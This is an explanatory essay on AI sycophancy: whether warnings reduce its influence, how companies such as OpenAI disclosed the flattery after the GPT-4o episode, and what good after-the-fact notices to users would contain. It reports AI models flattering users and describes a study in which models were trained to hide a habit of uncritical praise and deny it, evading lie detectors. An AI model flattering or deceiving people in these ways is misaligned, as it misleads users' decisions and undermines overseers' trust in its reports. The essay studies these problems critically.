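When questions have right answers, researchers can check whether a warning improves people's judgement or only makes them more suspicious. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested this with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a short general introduction. All 36 then worked on eight mathematics puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Half of the recommendations were wrong.

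| | Accepted correct recommendations | Accepted incorrect recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 81% | 56% |
| Full lesson | 63% | 49% |

The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling good recommendations from bad. They accepted significantly fewer correct recommendations, but the smaller drop for incorrect ones could easily have been chance. With so few students, the results are compatible with any change in the acceptance of incorrect recommendations from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. The study therefore can't show that short lessons never reduce over-reliance, and Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments with other AI systems in which short texts did reduce it.

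Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau found a similar problem, according to TRR 318, a research centre at Paderborn University in Germany. They asked people to classify images with advice from an AI whose quality declined during the experiment. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

Other teaching has had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy intervention helped students better regulate their use of language models in a science task.

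Training aimed specifically at sycophancy has had mixed results. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people with little experience of chatbots to imagine survival emergencies and rank items, first alone and then after talking to GPT-4o. On average, a person's first ranking included about two items that experts thought did not belong. The more such items people started with, the more of them appeared in the AI's advice.

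Halfway through the experiment, everyone watched a short video that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts. The other learned to watch for unearned agreement, keep their assumptions out of their prompts, and ask for criticism and evidence. Compared with the general tips, this training cut by about three-quarters the odds that the AI would repeat a wrong item in exactly the same position. But it did not reduce the total number of wrong items the AI repeated or improve people's final rankings. Because both groups had watched the video, the experiment can't show whether general awareness of sycophancy helped.

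### Why one warning may have worked better

The label experiment and the persuasion experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Label experiment | Persuasion experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | the user's own dispute | political questions |
| What the AI did | took the user's side | mostly argued against the user's view |
| What the warning described | a tendency to agree | possible motives and one-sided information |
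| When people saw the warning | throughout the conversation | before the conversation |

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be harder to discount than misinformation because it concerns people's view of themselves, not a claim about the world. But *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people in which agreeable chatbots also affected political opinions. Marvel and Ju tested warnings against this influence in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026). *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports that Marvel and Ju's labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI can cause in political discussions. A political subject is therefore not enough to make a warning work, which casts some doubt on the explanation from Ibrahim, Cheng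 and colleagues. However, overconfidence is partly a belief about one's own judgement, so their explanation could still be partly right.

Whether the AI agrees with the user may matter more than the subject. Orchinik and Rand's AI argued against people's starting views, except that it took a random side with people near the middle of the scale. Someone who had read the warning could resist by keeping the opinion they already had. To resist a sycophantic AI, a person has to question their own opinion while the AI gives them more reasons to hold it. This would explain why a warning worked against an AI that opposed its users and labels did not clearly work against AIs that agreed with them. But the experiments differ in many other ways, so this explanation is still a guess.

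Another possibility is that sycophancy works by making people feel understood, which the labels did not change. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* supports this with a three-week study of 1,364 participants. People who used a sycophantic AI became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the difference between them and people who used a neutral AI, while greater certainty did not account for it. This also fits Chan and Sengupta's finding that people can keep warm feelings towards a flatterer they have seen through. But the three-week study did not test warnings, and it measured where people wanted to go for advice, not whether they thought they were right.

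Vagueness is a less convincing explanation for the labels' weak results. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand gave some people a more specific warning that included which side the AI would argue for. It reduced persuasion by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning, and the difference was not significant. Both estimates are imprecise, so being specific may still help somewhat.

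However, even Orchinik and Rand's general warning mentioned a motive, which the sycophancy labels left out. Orchinik and Rand based the warning on research showing that people resist persuasion when they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. The sycophancy labels described only a tendency, which users could take for a harmless habit or a malfunction. The chatbot in the label experiment had been instructed to take the user's side, and a banner saying so would test whether mentioning a motive makes the difference.

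People may also accept that a warning is accurate but think it applies only to others, which psychologists call the third-person effect. The sycophancy labels made this easy, because they said the chatbot might agree with users "even when you are wrong". Someone who is sure they were right in a quarrel has no reason to think this describes them. But the reported results of the label experiment don't show whether people thought the warning applied to them. Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked even though it didn't single out its readers either, so the third-person effect doesn't make every general warning ineffective.

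Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues also suggest that a label may give people a false sense of understanding how an AI works, and so make them rely on it more. They cite Puppart and Aru for this, but in that study the students who read the full lesson accepted fewer of ChatGPT's recommendations.

The existing data can't separate most of these explanations. Researchers could test them by having the same AI agree or disagree with people, about either their own conduct or a public issue, with and without a warning that mentions a motive. They would also need to ask people's opinions before the conversation, as Orchinik and Rand did.

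### When disclosure makes advice worse

Research on human advisers suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In a 2005 study, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom profited if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose their conflict of interest, they exaggerated more. The people making the estimates discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

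The advisers' reaction doesn't carry over directly to a chatbot, because a banner on the user's screen doesn't change the model's answers unless the company also includes the text in the model's instructions. But the company might react like the advisers, by putting less effort into reducing the flattery if it felt that a warning had dealt with the problem. Nobody has tested this.

The listeners' reaction is more relevant, because people can't work out how far to discount an AI's praise from a warning that it "may" flatter them. That depends on how often the AI praises automatically, as in the worked example. A warning that included the rate would be more useful, although even simulated users who knew how sycophancy worked sometimes became certain of something false. The rate also varies between subjects, so a single figure for a whole chatbot could mislead people about their own case.

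### Plain AI labels in law

Legislators have paid more attention to telling people that a chatbot is an AI than to telling them that it flatters. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues say that recent legislative proposals on the social use of AI focus on plain AI disclosure. They cite California's Senate Bill 243 and New York's Senate Bill S9051B, among other measures. The California measure requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it was. The New York bill, according to its title, would prohibit AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors.

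A plain AI label is unlikely to protect people from flattery. It had no detectable effect in the label experiment, probably because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants did not know for certain whether an AI had written the replies. Those who believed that an AI had written a flattering reply trusted it less but were influenced about as much. A label can still stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a person.

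A ban on unsafe features could do more than warnings if it covered flattery, because it would change the chatbot instead of relying on users to notice a warning and apply it to themselves. The label experiment can't show how well either approach would protect children, because most of its participants were aged 25 to 44.

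## Telling users afterwards that past praise was inflated

Unlike a warning given before any praise, a later disclosure reaches people who have already believed the praise and may have spent money or changed their plans because of it. They have to revise that belief, then decide what to do about any choices they can't fully undo.

Suppose a user called Ruth wants to start a mobile dog-grooming business. Converting a van will cost $20,000, and she expects to earn $50,000 if the plan works and nothing if it doesn't. She first gives the plan a 30% chance. An AI calls it excellent. She takes this as an honest judgement and raises her estimate to 77%, as in the worked example. At 77%, she can expect a profit of $18,500. But if the AI praises automatically 90% of the time, the right estimate is 32%, and she can expect to lose about $4,000. A warning explaining this in advance should have stopped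 her from starting.

Suppose she learns about the flattery after spending $6,000 that she can't get back. Finishing the van will cost another $14,000, and she can expect to earn about $16,000, so she should carry on, even though she shouldn't have started the business. If she could still get the $6,000 back, she should stop.

A good disclosure would lower Ruth's estimate to 32% and leave the decision to her. One that is too reassuring will keep her estimate near 77%, while one that is too alarming may lower it to 10% and lead her to abandon a van that was worth finishing.

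### What OpenAI told its users

OpenAI's two statements about the GPT-4o episode are the best-known disclosures of this kind. The May statement was much more detailed than the brief one in April.

| | April statement | May statement |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Too much weight on short-term feedback | Several changes, including a new reward signal from users' ratings, that together weakened the main signal |
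| Period | "Last week's" update | Release on 24–25 April; withdrawal from 28 April, taking about a day |
| Behaviour affected | Answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous" | Flattery, and also validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions |
| Remedy | Withdrawal of the update, changes to training, more testing by users, a choice of personalities | Withdrawal of the update, sycophancy tests before launch, readiness to block a launch over behaviour, fuller release notes |
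| Past answers to reconsider | None | None |

A user who read the May statement could have searched their chat history from those few days for advice they had received while angry or in doubt. OpenAI didn't suggest this. Its advice to users, in the April statement, was about settings such as custom instructions, which affect only future conversations.

The omission mattered because users were unlikely to realize on their own that past praise had been inflated. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update, which it had expected to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. It also acknowledged that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Those who had asked for such advice in late April had the most reason to reconsider it.

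Giving exact dates may also mislead readers into assuming that answers from any other time were sound. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, which doesn't mean it was free of flattery. If Allan Brooks had read the May statement before starting his conversation a few days later, he could reasonably have concluded that the problem was over.

### Notifying individual users

Withdrawing a flattering model stops new flattery but leaves people believing the praise it already gave them. American advertising law has a similar gap. Gupta (2023), in *Correcting Corrective Advertising*, explains that a company caught making a false claim usually has to stop making it, and perhaps pay a penalty, but doesn't have to tell its customers that the claim was false. The company can go on profiting from people who still believe the claim.

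The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US regulator of advertising, can require a company to correct its past claims, but has done so only a few times since the leading case in 1977. One of those cases was a 2021 settlement with companies that had sold prisoners' families "unlimited" calling plans that provided no minutes. The companies had to post corrections on their websites and email customers on a list set by the FTC. Gupta reports that the settlement specified the exact wording and kept the requirement in force for two years.

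A coalition of 42 attorneys general wants AI companies to do something similar. It wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and asked them to commit to changes by 16 January 2026 (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* quotes a demand that companies "promptly, clearly, and directly notify users" who were exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs. The news site Storyboard18 (2025) compares this to the notices companies send after a data breach.

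After a breach, however, a company can often list the records that leaked. To send notices about flattery, it would have to judge which praise was undeserved. It could use an automatic grader, as Anthropic did in its study of personal guidance, but even a fairly good grader would make many mistakes. Suppose 9% of conversations are sycophantic, and the grader catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 conversations, it would flag 72 sycophantic ones and 91 non-sycophantic ones, so more than half of the notices would cast doubt on a fair answer.

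A company could avoid this by telling users how often its AI gave automatic praise in conversations like theirs, without claiming to know whether any particular compliment was deserved. Ruth needs that rate anyway to work out how much to revise her beliefs.

### How corrections affect trust

Research on corrective advertising suggests that correcting itself can hurt a company's image. *The Effects of Corrective Advertising on Company Image* (Armstrong, Franke and Russ, 1982) examined four waves of national telephone surveys carried out while the makers of Listerine mouthwash were running corrective advertisements, and found a small but statistically significant drop in the company's image. *Intended and Unintended Effects of Corrective Advertising on Beliefs and Evaluations* (Johar, 1996) found that corrective advertising lowered opinions of the advertiser among people who had thought well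 of it, but not among people who already thought badly of it.

If AI users react in the same way, a disclosure will reduce trust in a company most among its admirers. That isn't necessarily bad, because people who thought a flattering AI was objective trusted it too much, and a disclosure that didn't change their trust would have failed.

Distrust is harder to justify when it spreads to companies that have nothing to correct. Darke and colleagues found that distrust spread this way after products fell short of expectations, and a correction could have the same effect because it tells people they were misled. Andrew Wilson, a consumer psychologist, says that scepticism about advertising should be an open and impartial attempt to find the truth, not a defensive rejection of all advertising. He adds that researchers have raised similar concerns about forcing companies to correct misleading advertisements.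 An AI company should therefore tell people what to recheck and how, because a bare admission leaves them with little to do except distrust the company.

### What to put in a disclosure

Related research suggests five things to include. None of the studies described here tested them together, or on people whose own work an AI had flattered.

Greenspan and Loftus's enhanced debriefing, which named the false details people had heard, removed the effect of those details. A disclosure could similarly name the dates, the subjects and the forms the sycophancy took, such as compliments on business plans or support in quarrels. But users who are told to look for one form of sycophancy may overlook others.

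Wilson, Peter Darke and Jaideep Sengupta found this problem when they trained people to spot misleading advertisements. In the larger of two experiments, published in 2021, they divided 297 Americans into three groups. One group learned to spot endorsers who weren't real experts. Another learned that advertisers often mislead people who don't read critically, and that careful reading usually exposes the tricks. The third read an unrelated article. Everyone then saw an advertisement for a toolkit. An actor known for playing a keen woodworker endorsed the product, and a footnote limited the discount to club members.

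People who had learned about endorsers judged the actor's endorsement most harshly, so the training worked as intended. But when participants listed up to five thoughts about the advertisement, this group mentioned the footnote an average of 0.07 times, compared with 0.24 for the untrained group and 0.42 for the group with general training. Wilson attributes this to goal shielding, in which pursuing one goal suppresses closely related ones.

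The differences from the untrained group were only just statistically significant, and the analysis excluded roughly a quarter of participants because they couldn't identify the actor. Because every version of the advertisement in this experiment contained both tricks, the results can't show whether general training would have made people reject an honest advertisement, which is the equivalent of distrusting everything an AI says.

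A disclosure that covers only compliments could leave Ruth less alert to a one-sided list of arguments for her plan. It should include the known problems and encourage her to check anything else that influenced her decision.

OpenAI explained how its training had produced the flattery, which helps users judge whether it is likely to return. The process debriefing that worked in the suicide-note experiments instead explained how people go on believing a result after it has been discredited. A disclosure could cover both in two sentences. The second might tell Ruth that she has probably thought of her own reasons to believe in the plan since the AI praised it, and that she should check those too.

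Telling Ruth that the AI's arithmetic was unaffected could stop her from throwing away a sound budget. But the company should tell her this only if it has tested the arithmetic, because training a model to be warm can also make it worse at plain factual questions. If the company hasn't tested the AI's other answers, it should say so.

Even if Ruth revises her estimate perfectly, she only returns to about where she started. To learn more about the plan, she needs a new opinion. An honest reviewer would be best, but a partly corrected AI could also help. Suppose the new version praises automatically 25% of the time and otherwise judges as an honest reviewer would. Its praise should then raise her estimate from 0.32 to 0.55, and its criticism should lower it to 0.09. A company could offer this review when it discloses the flattery, though users may not want another opinion from the same source.

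Publishing how the old and new versions responded to the same weak plans is more convincing than promising to test for sycophancy. But this evidence can also remind users of the flattery. INSEAD Knowledge's *Why Advertising Safety Isn't Safe* describes research on China's 2008 milk scandal, which found that information about the safety of milk powder reminded people of the scandal. A company would probably do best to include the results in the disclosure itself, when users are already thinking about the problem, rather than advertise them later.

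### Two notices to the same user

A company could send Ruth a vague notice:

> Some of our assistant's recent answers may have been more supportive than we intended. We take this seriously and have made improvements.

Or it could send her a specific one:

> From 3 March to 20 April, our assistant automatically praised about nine in ten business plans, whatever their quality. You asked about your dog-grooming plan on 14 March. The praise is almost no evidence of whether the plan is good, so we suggest starting again from what you thought before you asked. We had trained the assistant partly on users' ratings, which tended to be higher for praise. It also tended to leave out objections. You may since have found your own reasons to believe in the plan, so we suggest checking those too, along with anything else that influenced your decision. In our tests, the assistant's arithmetic was as accurate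 as usual. The new version still praises about one plan in four automatically. You can ask it for a review that leaves out your name and past conversations. We also suggest asking someone who knows the trade before you spend more money.

The vague notice doesn't tell Ruth how often the AI flattered people, so her revision depends on how she reads it:

| Ruth's reading of the vague notice | Her new estimate |
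|---|---|
| It doesn't apply to me | 0.77 |
| A quarter of the praise was automatic | 0.53 |
| Half of it was automatic | 0.41 |
| Nearly all of it was automatic | 0.32 |
| The AI was hiding how bad my plan is | below 0.30 |

Someone who has already bought a van will probably prefer one of the first two readings, while an anxious person may prefer the last. The vague notice also gives Ruth no reason to treat the AI's budget differently from its praise, so she may accept both or reject both.

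The specific notice implies a figure of 0.32 and shows her that her plan isn't necessarily bad. She may still be too confident, as people often were after a debriefing. The notice could also mislead her if the nine-in-ten figure came from software start-ups and the AI had been more honest about dog grooming.

Researchers could test this by giving people AI praise for their own plans, sending them one of the two notices, and comparing their estimates with those of people who never received the praise. They should also ask about the budget to see whether distrust has spread.

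### When the AI confesses

Users who don't hear from the company may ask the AI whether it was flattering them, but a sycophantic AI may say yes just to agree with them. A Reddit user in Noshin and colleagues' study complained that ChatGPT answered "You're correct" whenever they pushed back, even when they were wrong.

An AI's confession that it flattered a user is weaker evidence of flattery if an AI that hadn't would often confess too. Suppose an AI that has flattered a user confesses 95% of the time when accused, and one that hasn't confesses 70% of the time. A user who thought there was a 50% chance of flattery should raise that to only 58% after a confession.

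Those rates are invented, but false confessions do occur. The Llama model in *Did you lie?* falsely confessed in response to direct questions. An accusation puts more pressure on a model, so it could produce more false confessions.

A model's denial that it flattered a user can be unreliable too. For *Did you lie?*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute also trained 13 models to have a hidden habit and deny it. One habit was to give uncritical praise to anyone who seemed to work at Anthropic and balanced feedback to everyone else. The models acknowledged their habits in their private reasoning but denied them when asked. Since the researchers had trained them to lie, this doesn't show how often ordinary models lie.

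The study does show how hard such lies are to detect. The researchers tested four lie detectors. Three examined the models' internal activity or the probabilities the models gave to possible answers, and were typically 50% to 65% accurate on these models, where 50% is chance. The fourth used the models' private reasoning and reached 82%, partly because the researchers had picked models whose beliefs were visible there. A user who sees only the final answer has even less information.

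Ruth could learn more by testing the AI than by questioning it:

1. She can accuse it of opposite faults in two new conversations, telling it in one that its review of her plan was too kind and in the other that the same review was too harsh. If it agrees both times, she should ignore both confessions.
2. She can ask for a blind reassessment by pasting the plan into a new conversation without saying who wrote it, what she hopes to hear or that an AI has already praised it. She should turn off the AI's memory of past conversations first. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.
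3. She can submit a second copy with a serious flaw, such as a schedule that has one person grooming 30 dogs a day. If the AI likes this version just as much, its opinion of the real plan is worth little.

Noshin and colleagues report that Anthropic also recommends starting a new conversation as one of six steps against sycophancy, along with others such as checking information against other sources and talking to someone you trust. A blind reassessment removes the AI's main reasons to flatter, but it doesn't give the AI knowledge it lacks. If the AI knows little about what dog owners in Ruth's town will pay, its honest opinion may be as wrong as its praise.

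### What a disclosure can cost

The Reddit user who abandoned a project might have lost less confidence and motivation if the disclosure had explained that automatic praise isn't evidence against the work and had offered a new assessment. The user would still have lost some confidence, because part of it came from praise that meant nothing.

Other users had wanted comfort more than an assessment. Noshin and colleagues report that some credited ChatGPT's validating replies with helping them recognise abuse, get through a mental health crisis or calm down during an autistic meltdown. One user defended a person going through a divorce who had found ChatGPT helpful even though it only flattered her. Telling these people that the warmth was automatic could take away comfort they rely on without giving them anything they need.

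But comfort and advice often come in the same reply. Another user in the study described people who had withdrawn from their friends because ChatGPT kept telling them they were right to. These people may value the support just as much, but they also have a decision to reconsider while their friends are still willing to hear from them.

These cases suggest that companies should decide whom to notify based on what people may have done because of the flattery. Someone who asked about leaving a job, stopping medication or investing their savings probably needs a personal notice, even if the news upsets them, but someone overpraised for a birthday poem doesn't. Companies also can't limit notices to people they know to be vulnerable, because sycophantic and delusional outputs have harmed people with no prior vulnerabilities, according to the attorneys general's letter (copy hosted by the Iowa Attorney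 General).

A written notice may not be enough for someone having a delusion, who could take it as further proof of a cover-up. That person may need help from a relative or a doctor, but alerting them would require the company to reveal a private conversation.

Waiting can also hurt users, because people like Ruth keep spending while the company measures how often its AI flattered people and which answers were affected. The company could immediately send a short notice asking people to put off any large decision based on the AI's opinion, and send the details later. Even a vague notice would help Ruth if it arrived while she could still get her $6,000 back.
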